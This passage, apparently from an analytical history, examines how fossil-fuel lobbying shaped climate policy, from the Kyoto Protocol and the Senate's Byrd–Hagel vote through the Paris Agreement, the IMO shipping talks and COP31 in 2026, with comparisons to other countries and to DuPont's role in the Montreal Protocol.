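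The campaign began about two months after the Byrd–Hagel vote, so it cannot explain that vote. O'Keefe claimed that it was very successful in turning the public against Kyoto. If so, the effect did not last, since most Americans told pollsters in April 2001 that they wanted the United States to join the treaty. The campaign may have done more to remind senators that voting for the treaty would hurt them politically.

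The first half of the slogan was partly true, which made it hard to answer. Developing countries belonged to the UNFCCC and would be parties to the Protocol, but they would have no emission targets. Anyone could check this without understanding an economic model or a climate record. A senator who doubted the science could raise this objection, and so could one who thought climate change was so serious that every large emitter had to act.

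It also turned carbon leakage into a question of fairness to American workers, whose jobs might move to Mexico along with the emissions. A draft study by the Energy Department's Argonne National Laboratory gave this fear some official support. It found that emission limits on six energy-intensive industries in developed countries would mainly move production elsewhere without significantly reducing emissions. Senators quoted the study's prediction that all American primary aluminium plants could close by 2010.

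But the second half of the slogan was a much stronger claim than the first. Aluminium and steel are unusually exposed to foreign competition and energy prices, but most of an economy cannot move to Mexico. Even ABARE had estimated that leakage would offset only about 14 percent of the developed countries' cuts.

Larry Craig of Idaho made a different argument, showing the Senate a chart suggesting that greenhouse gas concentrations in 2100 would hardly change even if the United States stopped emitting altogether. He was right that rich countries could not solve the problem alone, because emissions from developing countries were growing quickly. But almost any country could use the same calculation to excuse itself, and a treaty was supposed to deal with that difficulty.

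There was also a reasonable case for requiring rich countries to cut emissions first. The United States had about 4 percent of the world's people and produced about 20 percent of its carbon emissions. Murray pointed out that developed countries had historically emitted more per person and could better afford to cut. Wirth said the United States should "pull a heavier oar at the beginning", but McConnell objected that pulling harder on one oar makes a boat go in circles.

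Some opponents of Kyoto distrusted the objection that it exempted developing countries, because this argument conceded too much. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in *Seizing the High Ground* that demanding cuts from every country made sense only if global warming was a serious threat requiring action by all governments. The Senate's resolution had referred to "the need for global action on climate change". Opponents would also have lost their main argument if a developing country had accepted a target.

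In practice they ran little risk, because the developing countries were determined to keep their exemption. To satisfy the Senate, the administration would have had to reopen the bargain underlying the whole negotiation, with less than five months left to negotiate.

### Kyoto and the unsent treaty

Before the Kyoto conference, the United States proposed that developed countries return their emissions to 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty* describes this as less ambitious than many other governments wanted, though many American businesses still feared the cost. Some senators said Clinton's proposal complied with Byrd–Hagel, but a colleague told them, in remarks printed in the Congressional Record, that it did not meet the resolution's condition on developing countries.

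The resolution seems to have given American negotiators little leverage of the kind Putnam described, at least on the issue that the Senate cared about most. Frank Murkowski of Alaska had predicted that it would strengthen their position. Brulle cites earlier research that found it damaged American credibility by showing other governments that the president and the Senate disagreed. Those governments had less reason to offer anything in return for American concessions if the Senate was likely to reject the treaty anyway.

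Vice President Al Gore went to Kyoto and told the American delegation to be more flexible if that would secure a deal. The United States accepted a target of 7 percent below 1990 levels, stricter than its own proposal. In return it obtained emissions trading, credit for projects abroad and credit for carbon absorbed by forests. Dessai and colleagues report that American negotiators later said they had accepted the 7 percent target only on the condition that they could fully use the forest provisions.

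These terms at least partly addressed the Senate's worry about cost. But the resolution probably did not produce them, because the administration already wanted flexibility. Lieberman said during the July debate that the administration's negotiators had made flexibility an absolute prerequisite for any agreement. The finished treaty still set no targets for developing countries, so it failed the Senate's first condition.

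#### Adoption and signature

Governments adopted the Protocol in December 1997, but the United States did not sign it until November 1998. Some accounts, including Brulle's, place the American signature at Kyoto. The difference matters because the Senate's resolution had specifically advised the administration not to sign such an agreement. The administration ignored the Senate's views on what to negotiate when it agreed to the text at Kyoto, but it did not go against the advice on signing until eleven months later.

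The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, attacked the decision to sign the Protocol in *Why the Kyoto Signing Signals Disregard For Congress*. It warned that other countries would treat the signature as binding and that the United States would have to honour it. The warning proved wrong, since the next president rejected the Protocol without first seeking release from the signature.

Clinton never sent the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate. Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, had said after Kyoto that the Senate would not ratify a "flawed" climate treaty. The administration hoped to win more Senate votes by persuading developing countries to join a trading system at the fourth COP, in Buenos Aires in November 1998, but the effort failed. Brulle adds that the scandal over Clinton's relationship with Monica Lewinsky had used up much of the president's political capital.

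Governments had also left important rules unfinished. At the sixth COP, in The Hague in November 2000, the European Union wanted countries to make at least half of their reductions at home. The United States wanted no limit on emissions trading and claimed that its managed forests absorbed 300 million tonnes of carbon a year. The talks collapsed over these disputes and several others, including aid to developing countries and penalties for missing a target. Until governments settled the trading rules, the administration could not show the Senate that its low estimate of the treaty's cost was realistic. Clinton still wanted a deal before he left office, but a further meeting in Ottawa also failed.

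### Why the coalition lost members

O'Keefe had called the Protocol "a terrible deal" and promised to "campaign hard". For 1998, the GCC and the Global Climate Information Project planned a new publicity campaign about what they called the treaty's "glaring holes". They brought in the public relations firms Ruder Finn and Shandwick, then tried to raise the money for the campaign.

Most members would not pay because they thought the Byrd–Hagel Resolution and the Republican majority already made ratification impossible. A GCC official told Brulle that "the appetite just wasn't there for it". Brulle found no evidence of a significant public relations campaign that year, although the GCC circulated another cost study, which estimated the direct impact at $2,700 for a family of four.

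The official was explaining a failure to raise funds, so he had less reason to boast than O'Keefe did. His account also fits Olson's theory, because once the treaty seemed dead, a company had little to gain from another contribution.

Companies had begun to leave the GCC before then. BP left in October 1996, after the campaign against Ben Santer had failed to discredit the IPCC. The GCC kept insisting that humans were not changing the climate even as evidence grew that they were, and Brulle presents BP's departure as a sign of strain over this position. Most of the major oil companies and carmakers followed over the next few years. Shareholders had put forward resolutions on the subject, and the environmental group Ozone Action was campaigning for companies to resign.

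A GCC official gave a less flattering reason for leaving, that many American companies expected the treaty never to be ratified and "turned their attention elsewhere". This cannot explain why BP left more than a year before Kyoto, but it may well explain some of the later departures. By then a company could improve its reputation by resigning without becoming any more likely to have to cut its emissions. Both explanations could be true of the same company, since it is easier to agree to a shareholder resolution that does not make required cuts more likely.

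Companies' departures from the GCC did not bring the United States closer to ratifying the Kyoto Protocol. Companies that left did not necessarily lobby senators to ratify it. An oil company could also leave the coalition and still be represented in it through the American Petroleum Institute. In March 2000 the GCC restricted its membership to trade associations.

The treaty's supporters also needed 67 Senate votes, far more than its opponents needed to block it. By April 2001 the *Financial Times* was describing a deep divide among businesses over Kyoto, but that divide was not enough to produce those votes. Coal states still had mines to protect, developing countries still had no targets, and the unions' objection had never depended on BP's position.

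### The rejection of March 2001

During the 2000 campaign, George W. Bush, a former oilman, called Kyoto "a bad deal for America and Americans" but also promised to regulate carbon dioxide from power plants. After Bush took office, Hagel asked him to clarify his policy. Bush replied on 13 March 2001 in a letter to Hagel and three other senators, all of them sponsors of the 1997 resolution.

In the letter, Bush abandoned his promise on power plants, arguing that keeping it would raise electricity prices by pushing utilities from coal to more expensive natural gas. He opposed Kyoto because it exempted "80 percent of the world" and would seriously harm the economy. These objections matched the two conditions in the Byrd–Hagel Resolution, and he cited the Senate's 95–0 vote for it. Byrd was among the senators who criticised him for abandoning the Protocol.

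The United States had never ratified the Protocol, so it had no membership to give up, and Bush only needed to announce that he would not seek ratification. Brulle's statement that the administration "formally withdrew" that month is therefore inaccurate.

Bush also showed little interest in better terms. According to Dessai and colleagues, the European Union was reportedly willing to renegotiate parts of the Protocol to bring the United States back in, and European and Japanese delegations went to Washington to argue for its return. The administration did not take up the offer. If the exemption for developing countries had been Bush's only objection, he might at least have tested whether other governments would now change it.

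Bush said he was responding to an energy crisis, but Dessai and colleagues report that many experts thought this was a cover for helping the coal and oil industries. Those industries had sympathetic listeners in the administration. Vice President Dick Cheney, like Bush, had worked in oil, and two sponsors of Byrd–Hagel, John Ashcroft and Spencer Abraham, had joined the cabinet. But these men had political views of their own, and Abraham came from Michigan, where carmakers and their unions were powerful.

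#### "In part, based on input from you"

The document that people most often quote as proof of the GCC's influence is a set of talking points dated 21 June 2001, for a meeting between the coalition and Paula Dobriansky, an under secretary of state. The officials who wrote it suggested that she tell the GCC, "POTUS [the president] rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you." Brulle describes the meeting as one with White House staff, but the Climate Investigations Center identifies the document as a State Department briefing for Dobriansky.

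The line is good evidence that the GCC had given the administration its views and that officials wanted a friendly relationship with the group. They would hardly have suggested saying this to a group they thought the president had ignored, and they wrote the briefing for internal use, so they were not trying to impress the public.

The State Department document is much weaker evidence that the GCC changed Bush's decision. Officials often flatter the people they are about to meet, and they might thank a lobby even if its advice had made no difference. The staff who wrote the document may not have known what had persuaded the president. They were writing three months after the decision and said only "in part", and Bush had opposed the treaty before he was elected. A memorandum from early 2001 showing that he changed his mind after hearing from the GCC would be much stronger evidence. Such a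 document would be especially useful on the power-plant promise, because Bush did reverse his position there.

By the time of the meeting, the coalition had little left to do. It had testified to Congress three more times after Buenos Aires, twice about Kyoto and once against a bill to regulate power plants. It stopped operating that summer and announced on 29 January 2002 that it had disbanded.

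## Fossil-fuel lobbying from the carbon-pricing bills to the present, 2003–2026

After Kyoto, other governments had good reason to doubt any American promise that Congress had not already written into law. A president who wanted to offer a serious emission target at a COP therefore needed a domestic law to deliver it. Industries that opposed a target could block it by defeating the law, and from 2003 much of their lobbying in the United States and Australia was against carbon-pricing bills.

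### Three defeats in the Senate

The American bills all relied on cap and trade. The government caps total emissions from the companies the law covers and issues allowances that add up to the cap. A company needs an allowance for every tonne it emits, and can buy allowances from other companies or sell those it doesn't need. Because the cap fixes these companies' total emissions, a country with such a law can promise other governments a specific emissions level with some confidence.

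Senators John McCain and Joseph Lieberman introduced the first carbon-pricing bill in 2003, and the Senate rejected it by 55 votes to 43. It rejected a second version in 2005 by 60 to 38. In 2008 Republican senators stopped a third bill, from Lieberman and John Warner. Franta documents that opponents repeatedly quoted Charles River Associates (CRA). James Inhofe told the Senate that the 2005 bill would destroy 1.306 million jobs in 2020.

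Franta credits CRA with a key role in these defeats, but the speech he quotes against the first bill is from the 2004 Congressional Record, after the Senate had voted. Inhofe said in 2013 that CRA was "a credible group that to my knowledge no one has challenged", but the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had commissioned a critique in 2005. In 2015 he applied an old estimate for cap and trade, $300 billion to $400 billion a year, to President Obama's plan for regulating power stations, which was a different policy.

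President Bush was not offering a binding target in these years, so the three defeats did not change what American negotiators asked for. But they showed other governments how many more votes his successor would need. The best result was 48 votes, in a failed attempt to end debate on the 2008 bill. Ending debate took 60 votes, and approving a treaty took 67.

### The companies that wanted a bill

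Some companies expected a law eventually and preferred to help write it. Suppose a power company emits 50 million tonnes a year and allowances sell for $15 a tonne. If the government auctions the allowances, the company pays $750 million a year. If the government gives it enough free allowances, it pays nothing. The national cap is the same either way, so the company can lobby hard for free allowances without opposing the cap.

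In 2007 a group of large companies and environmental organisations formed the U.S. Climate Action Partnership to seek a cap-and-trade law. BP, ConocoPhillips and the coal-burning utility Duke Energy joined. Bartosiewicz and Miley report that the Partnership had 32 members by the end of 2008, and describe it as an attempt by environmental groups to bring industry into negotiations after years of losing to it.

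In June 2009 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill by Henry Waxman and Edward Markey that would have cut emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020. It would have given away most of the allowances at first, much as the Partnership had proposed. Opponents again turned to CRA. Representative Virginia Foxx called the firm "independent" and said the bill would mean 2.3 to 2.7 million fewer jobs each year through 2030. The bill never reached a vote in the Senate.

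The political scientist Theda Skocpol examined the failure in *Naming the Problem* (2013). According to Harvard Magazine's summary of her argument, *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013), the Partnership concentrated on deals in Congress and neglected its political base. It needed Republican votes because Democrats from fossil-fuel states reliably opposed carbon limits. It expected its business members to bring in those votes, but they did not bring in enough.

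Joining the Partnership did not commit a company to much. BP and ConocoPhillips remained members of the American Petroleum Institute, which campaigned against the House bill, and both left the Partnership in February 2010. They need not have joined in bad faith. A company can sincerely prefer a bill with free allowances to one without them and still be content with no bill at all. But an ally of that kind is more useful for settling a bill's content than for getting it passed. (Statistical estimates of how much lobbying reduced the bill's chances are a separate question.)

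This defeat did affect the American position abroad. At the Copenhagen COP in December 2009, Obama offered an emissions cut "in the range of" 17 percent, the figure in the House bill, and the formal pledge depended on Congress passing a law. When Senate leaders gave up on a climate bill in July 2010, the pledge had no law behind it. His administration turned to regulating carbon dioxide under the Clean Air Act. This required no new votes in Congress, but it left the rules easier for a later president to undo than a law would have been.

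### Australia's carbon price and its repeal

After ratifying Kyoto, Kevin Rudd's Australian Labor government spent two years preparing a cap-and-trade law, the Carbon Pollution Reduction Scheme. Mining and manufacturing groups lobbied for exemptions, compensation and delay. The economist Ross Garnaut, who had advised on the policy, called this lobbying "the most pervasive vested-interest pressure on the policy process" since the government of 1929–32.

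The Australian Industry Group complained that the scheme would affect businesses with "around 1 million jobs" (Hudson 2020, *A bit rich*). It was counting jobs at companies whose costs would rise, not jobs that would be lost. In late 2009 the coal industry ran advertisements in marginal constituencies with the slogan "Let's Cut Emissions, Not Jobs".

The Senate rejected the scheme for a second time on 2 December 2009, days before the Copenhagen conference. The Greens voted against it because they thought it too weak, so industry pressure was not the only cause. Rudd went to Copenhagen without a law. Australia pledged to cut emissions 5 percent below their 2000 level by 2020, and by up to 25 percent if other countries did enough.

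Rudd shelved the scheme in April 2010 and his popularity collapsed. He then proposed a tax on mining profits, and the mining industry spent A$22 million on advertising against it in six weeks. In June his party replaced him with his deputy, Julia Gillard.

Gillard led a minority government and needed the votes of independents and a Green, who insisted on a joint committee to design a carbon price. In Hudson's *Enacted Inertia* (2020), the economist Frank Jotzo explains that the committee published no drafts for businesses to react to and announced only the final agreement. Parliament passed the law in 2011. Keeping lobbyists out of the drafting probably helped, since they had spent two years weakening Rudd's scheme.

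Australian mining and business groups advertised against the Gillard government's carbon price, which they called the "world's highest carbon tax", a description that critics disputed. Greg Combet, Gillard's climate minister, recalled a coal executive who denied the government's right to price carbon but conceded that his company had included a carbon price in its investment decisions for years.

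Tony Abbott's conservative government repealed the carbon price in July 2014. The Australian Industry Group welcomed the repeal, as did the Business Council of Australia, which had supported carbon pricing in 2006. Hudson presents all this as a long and largely successful defence by fossil-fuel interests. But Abbott had made repeal a central campaign promise, and a party that expects to win votes by opposing a tax can decide to oppose it without being lobbied.

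The repeal hurt Australia's credibility more than it changed the country's formal position. Abbott kept the 5 percent target and paid companies to cut emissions instead of charging them for emitting. In 2017 a government review concluded that Australia was on track to meet its international obligations. Counting the surplus from its generous Kyoto target made those obligations easier to meet. At later COPs other governments objected to Australia's plan to use the same surplus towards its Paris pledge, and it dropped the plan in 2020.

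A new Labor government passed a law in 2022 setting a stricter target of cutting emissions to 43 percent below the 2005 level by 2030. Four years later the climate minister, Chris Bowen, presided over the negotiations at COP31.

### How the Senate shaped the Paris Agreement

American negotiators preparing for the Paris COP of December 2015 had no realistic prospect of winning the 67 Senate votes needed to approve a treaty, so they sought an agreement that the president could join without a Senate vote.

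Under the Paris Agreement, each country decides its own pledge. The treaty legally requires it to submit a pledge every five years and report on its progress, but not to achieve the figure it chose. Many American opponents of the Kyoto Protocol had objected to its binding targets.

The legal argument for bypassing the Senate relied on the UNFCCC, which the Senate had approved in 1992 and which already required the United States to report its emissions and take measures to limit them. AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) explains that Obama, and later Joe Biden, used that approval to justify joining Paris. A binding emission target would have been a new obligation, which the 1992 approval could not so easily justify. On the last day of the conference, American officials found that the text said developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets.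 They insisted on "should", and the French presidency treated the change as a correction.

Governments also chose this design because China and India did not want binding targets and because countries had already begun to submit their own pledges after Copenhagen. But the Senate's resistance limited what other countries could usefully propose, since the United States could hardly have joined an agreement like Kyoto. To the extent that the Global Climate Coalition helped produce that resistance in 1997, its lobbying affected a treaty that governments wrote 13 years after the coalition disbanded.

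In Putnam's terms, the negotiators found a deal within the American win-set by removing the Senate from ratification. The disadvantage was that a later president could also leave without asking the Senate.

### The NERA study

President Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. He said complying would cost 6.5 million industrial jobs and $7,000 of annual household income by 2040, figures from a report that the consulting firm NERA had published that March. David Montgomery and Paul Bernstein, formerly of CRA, were among its four authors.

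*Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Regulations On the Industrial Sector* (2017), by Bernstein, Montgomery and colleagues, was prepared for the American Council for Capital Formation's research centre, according to its title page. The council opposes much business regulation, and its chief economist cited Montgomery's work to Congress in 1998 as evidence against the Kyoto Protocol. The energy institute of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, also supported the study. Eule (2017), then a vice president at the institute, announced the results under both organisations' names and added a third figure, a $3 trillion cost to the economy.

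NERA Economic Consulting later described the scenario, which covered 2016 to 2040 and required industrial companies to contribute to the national cut in emissions. In it, emissions met Obama's pledge of a 26 to 28 percent cut from the 2005 level by 2025, then continued towards an 80 percent cut by 2050.

The American pledge under Paris ended in 2025. Trump's figures were for 2040, by which time the modelled economy had spent 15 years pursuing the 80 percent cut. The Obama administration was discussing that cut as a goal, but the Paris Agreement did not require it, and a future president could have chosen a weaker goal. Trump's figures were therefore not estimates of what the existing pledge would cost.

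Requiring industry to cut emissions also tends to raise the estimated cost, because factories may have to make expensive cuts while cheaper ones are available elsewhere. Like CRA's 1997 study, the report counted the costs of cutting emissions without subtracting the benefits of less warming.

The World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, criticised the study in *U.S. Chamber of Commerce's Energy Institute Misleads on Climate Action Costs*, arguing that extensive research had found that well-designed policies could cut emissions at reasonable cost. The Chamber's institute, by then called the Global Energy Institute, replied that existing regulations fell well short of Obama's pledge and that the study estimated the cost of filling the gap. That is a fair reason to model additional policies up to 2025, but it does not justify presenting losses in 2040 as the cost of the Paris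 Agreement.

The study was probably not the reason Trump left the Paris Agreement, since he had promised during the 2016 campaign to leave, but it gave him official-sounding numbers to support the decision. Those numbers came from business lobbies, even though ExxonMobil, the largest American oil company, had publicly urged his administration to stay in.

### Leaving Paris and the UNFCCC

The first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect in November 2020, and Biden reversed it within months. Trump gave notice again when he returned to office in January 2025, and the United States left for the second time on 27 January 2026 (The Brussels Times, *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter*, 2026).

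That month the administration also announced that it would leave the UNFCCC itself, along with dozens of other international organisations. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called such institutions wasteful, badly run and in some cases "a threat to our nation's sovereignty, freedoms, and general prosperity". The United Nations has since received formal notice of the withdrawal, which will take effect on 27 February 2027, according to the Spanish outlet OKdiario's *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027*. In December 2026 the United States was therefore outside the Paris Agreement but still a party to the convention.

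Leaving the UNFCCC could make the American absence last longer. Biden was able to rejoin Paris quickly because the United States still belonged to the UNFCCC. A future president would first have to rejoin it, either by winning 67 votes in the Senate or by arguing that the Senate's 1992 vote still counts. Legal scholars disagree about whether that argument would work.

This decision is harder to connect to industry lobbying than Bush's rejection of Kyoto, for which State Department officials had suggested giving the GCC some credit. By 2026 the United States had no binding target to escape, and the administration had its own reasons for distrusting international institutions.

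### The fight over shipping emissions

The American government still took part in talks where it could block a binding rule. The most important were at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping regulator, which has 176 member states. In April 2025 a majority of governments there approved the Net-Zero Framework, which would limit the greenhouse gases emitted per unit of energy a ship uses. It would cover ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce over 85 percent of shipping emissions.

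The framework sets a strict limit and a looser one, both of which tighten between 2028 and 2035. A ship that misses the strict limit must buy "remedial units", at a higher price if it also misses the looser one. The money would go into a fund to reward cleaner ships and help vulnerable countries. Pacific island states had wanted a flat charge on all shipping emissions and already regarded this plan as a compromise.

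Governments met in October 2025 to adopt it. Trump called it a "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping", and his administration threatened sanctions against countries that voted in favour, as reported in The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet*. Governments voted 57 to 49 for Saudi Arabia's proposal to delay the decision by a year. The IMO can decide by majority, so opponents could not block adoption just by withholding consensus, as they can at a COP. They had to change other governments' votes, and threatening those governments was one way to do that.

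The framework remained largely intact after talks in September 2026, despite a push by the United States and oil producers to weaken it, according to Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026). At the decisive meeting, which ended on 4 December, most countries still supported the core design, but governments again postponed adoption, this time until October 2027 at the earliest.

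They also agreed to continue from a weaker text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the text would start with a single limit, split it into two at an unspecified date, and leave the targets open. A group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq suggested that a company that missed its target could invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. The company might then earn a return on what it spent for exceeding the limit. Ships would not have to comply before 2030, and even this text may not win a majority.

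Only part of the shipping industry opposed the framework. The leading associations asked for "practical, effective and fit-for-purpose" rules. Some owners sided with the opponents, particularly those who had invested heavily in ships fuelled by liquefied natural gas, according to Dnews' *Greek Shipowners Get Reprieve as Global Shipping Climate Deal Is Delayed Again*. Those owners had an obvious commercial interest in delay. But the documented pressure on other countries came from governments, above all the United States, and there is much less evidence of what companies asked those governments to do.

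### Counting lobbyists at the COPs

Companies' presence is easier to track at the COPs, where the UNFCCC publishes lists of participants. Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of campaign groups, searches these lists for people with fossil-fuel connections. It counted 2,456 fossil-fuel lobbyists at COP28 in Dubai in 2023, 1,773 at COP29 in Baku and 1,602 at COP30 in Belém, or about one in 25 participants there.

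In these counts, the coalition included people if it could reasonably assume that their organisation or delegation wanted to influence policy on behalf of the fossil-fuel industry. The counts would therefore include an oil company's renewable-energy manager who never spoke to a negotiator, and might miss a lobbyist who gave no affiliation.

At COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026, the coalition counted differently. Kick Big Polluters Out's *Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks* (2026) lists 103 companies and associations with poor scores from InfluenceMap, a think tank that rates corporate lobbying on climate policy. Sixty were fossil-fuel groups, and the others included banks, food companies and Amazon. The largest delegation, with 29 people, belonged to an association that promotes emissions trading. (The coalition's five categories add up to 105, so it may have put some groups in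 two categories.) These figures don't show whether more or fewer fossil-fuel lobbyists came to Antalya than to Belém.

The Center for International Environmental Law also counted 700 lobbyists for carbon capture, and the news site DeSmog counted 260 for food and farming, according to *Szare eminencje na szczycie klimatycznym* in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. ExxonMobil appears both in the carbon-capture count and on the coalition's list, so adding the totals would count some people twice.

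The type of badge is a better guide to access than the total number of delegates. Of the coalition's delegates at COP31, 203 came with non-governmental organisations and 222 on "overflow" badges, which governments can give to people outside their negotiating teams. Türkiye, the host, invited 45 as guests. Only 31 were on countries' official delegations, where they were best placed to see negotiating papers and advise the officials who decided what to accept.

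UN rules require some disclosure. Since 2023 registration has included questions about participants' affiliation and their relationship to whoever nominated them. In 2025 the UNFCCC secretariat also began asking participants from observer organisations, but not those with government badges, who was paying for their attendance. Down To Earth's *Over 100 major polluter groups represented at climate summit* (2026) reports Transparency International's finding that 19 percent of participants on national delegations at COP31 had not disclosed their relationship to the delegation. Because disclosure does not keep anyone out of the talks, the campaigners also want a conflict-of-interest policy.

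High attendance by lobbyists does not show that they changed the result. The coalition counted the most lobbyists at COP28, where governments agreed for the first time to transition away from fossil fuels. COP28 was also by far the largest COP, which helps explain the number. An unnamed oil company representative told Down To Earth that the industry attends to help develop practical solutions. A lobbyist would say this whether or not it was true, but the attendance lists are not enough to disprove it.

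COP31 ended on 22 November without an overall agreement. The last draft did not mention fossil fuels and kept its references to carbon capture, which many oil companies would have welcomed. The European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others objected, according to the Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), written for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, Chatterjee and Kung instead blame the European Union for threatening to walk out. They say many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weak provisions on finance.

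Neither account identifies a company that wrote or removed a sentence. Showing that would require evidence such as the Kuwaiti amendments in Don Pearlman's handwriting, or a negotiator's account of what a lobbyist asked for and what the delegation did next. Oil exporters also had their own reasons to keep fossil fuels out of the text, and the COP's rules still let them do so. Governments at Antalya again failed to agree on how the UNFCCC should take decisions, and left the question for the next COP.

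## How far lobbying explains what countries did

Fossil-fuel companies lobbied against the Kyoto Protocol. The United States never ratified it, and Australia didn't until December 2007. But both countries also had a lot of coal, both had conservative governments when they refused, and an American president would have needed the votes of 67 senators to ratify it. Any of these might have kept a country out even with little lobbying.

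### What the other explanations predict

Cutting emissions costs some countries more than others, and a government might refuse a treaty because of an honest estimate of its own costs, without any company asking it to. If cost explains what countries did, those facing the most expensive cuts should have resisted a treaty whether or not their industries lobbied. Norway doesn't fit this pattern. It had few cheap cuts left because hydropower already supplied nearly all its electricity, and it earned much of its income from oil and gas. Yet it introduced a carbon tax in 1991 and ratified Kyoto in 2002, though with a target that let its emissions rise by 1 percent. Norway also counts against the lobbying explanation, since its oil industry was powerful.

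Another explanation is free-riding. Every country benefits from the cuts that others make, so each would prefer to leave the cutting to the others. If governments think this way, they would make their own promises depend on everyone else's, and a treaty would fall apart when a large member left. The Senate's 95–0 vote in 1997 and John Howard's complaint that the United States and the developing countries had no targets are both consistent with this. But the European Union, Japan and Canada all ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002, even though President Bush had rejected it the year before.

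If party ideology drives a country's position, that position should change when the government does, even though the country's coal mines and costs stay the same. Australia's position changed on the day Kevin Rudd took office, and the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice under Donald Trump and rejoined it once under Joe Biden. Neither cost nor the size of an industry can explain such quick reversals. Ideology isn't entirely separate from lobbying, though, because a party's views on energy may partly result from decades of industry money and argument.

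Institutions such as the US Senate's two-thirds rule should make the same lobbying more effective in some countries than in others. The Senate has also held up treaties that fossil-fuel companies did not oppose. It rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, and for decades it did not approve the Law of the Sea convention, which the American oil industry wanted. But it approved the UNFCCC by voice vote. The rule makes a treaty easy to block, but at least a third of senators still need a reason to do so.

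If the lobbying explanation is right, companies change the result by organising, even where cost, party and institutions are the same, but two countries almost never match on all three.

### Why coal makes the causes hard to separate

A country with a large coal industry will usually find it more expensive to cut emissions than a country with none. It will also have coal companies that can pay for lobbyists, and miners who vote. If it refuses a treaty, coal is probably the reason, but the refusal may be due to the national cost, the voters or the lobby. Someone comparing many countries would therefore find that those with big coal lobbies tend to refuse, even if the lobbyists had achieved nothing.

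One remedy is to compare countries that face similar costs, but this requires cost estimates that are independent of the industry. In the 1990s, the industry had helped pay for the models behind many of the best-known estimates.

Companies also lobby hardest when they have the most to lose. Kyle Meng, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, estimated from share prices that the Waxman–Markey cap-and-trade bill of 2009 would have reduced the value of listed American companies by $150 billion, about 1 percent of the total. In a later article, *Political lobbying and climate policy*, he put companies' spending on lobbying over the bill at more than $700 million, which is about half a percent of that loss. A senator from a state where these losses would fall could have opposed the bill without ever meeting a lobbyist. (Losses to shareholders are not the same as the cost to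 the country, which also depends on what consumers pay and how much climate damage the bill prevents.)

### Europe, Japan and Canada

European companies were only slightly keener on binding measures than American ones. In 1992 the European Commission proposed a tax on carbon and energy that would start at $3 per barrel of oil and rise to $10 by 2000. The employers' federation and energy-intensive companies campaigned against it. The Commission made the tax conditional on similar action by the United States and Japan, and the member states, which had to agree unanimously on taxes, never adopted it.

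Yet the European Union went to Kyoto asking for a 15 percent cut in emissions and ratified the Protocol in May 2002. The low cost of cutting emissions helps explain this, since Britain was already replacing coal with gas and East German industry had collapsed. European governments also usually control a majority in parliament, so companies had no equivalent of the 34 US senators who can block a treaty. They had defeated the proposed European carbon tax, which a single government could block.

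Japan's main business federation, Keidanren, also preferred voluntary measures. In June 1997 it launched a plan under which its industries would try to keep their carbon dioxide emissions in 2010 at or below the 1990 level. Its members worried about competing with American companies that had no target. The government ratified the treaty anyway in June 2002, after winning the concessions of 2001. As host of the conference, it would also have found it embarrassing to abandon a treaty named after a Japanese city. But it relied heavily on Keidanren's voluntary plan to meet the target. In 2010 Japan announced it would not accept a target for Kyoto's second period, since the treaty still put no limits on the United States or China. Keidanren agreed with that decision, but concern about free-riding explains it about as well as lobbying does.

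Canada is the most useful comparison because its economy resembles the American and Australian ones, and its oil industry was growing. Oil producers, manufacturers and the government of Alberta campaigned against Kyoto in 2002. Jean Chrétien's Liberal government did not need a vote in parliament to ratify the treaty, and it ratified that December. The same month, his natural resources minister promised oil producers that they would not have to pay more than C$15 per tonne of carbon dioxide or cut emissions more than 15 percent below projected levels. The companies failed to prevent ratification, but they limited what it would cost them.

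By 2008 Canada's emissions were nearly a quarter above their 1990 level, while its Kyoto target was 6 percent below that level. Stephen Harper, who had once called Kyoto a "socialist scheme", had been leading a Conservative government for two years. In December 2011 his environment minister announced that Canada would withdraw from Kyoto, saying that staying in would cost about C$14 billion, largely for credits from abroad. He also said that a treaty that did not cover the United States and China could not work, an argument close to the Global Climate Coalition's 1997 slogan.

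A change of governing party is the most direct explanation for Canada's withdrawal. But industry may have contributed indirectly by helping to keep domestic rules weak. Those rules let emissions grow, which by 2011 had made it much more expensive to stay in the treaty and comply. Lobbying that seems to affect only how a country carries out a treaty can therefore affect whether it remains a member. The size of this effect in Canada is hard to judge, because the Liberals were slow to regulate anyone and the oil sands would have expanded anyway.

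### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, is the usual counterexample, because the largest manufacturer came to support controls on its own product. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. After two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, the company argued for more than a decade that the evidence did not justify further regulation. In September 1986, a year before governments adopted the treaty, DuPont said it would support an international limit.

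The American industry accepted a cap on the growth of CFCs but still objected to the deep cuts that the American government wanted. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As late as 4 March 1988, DuPont's chief executive told three senators that the evidence did not justify stopping production. Later that month, after a scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere as well, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

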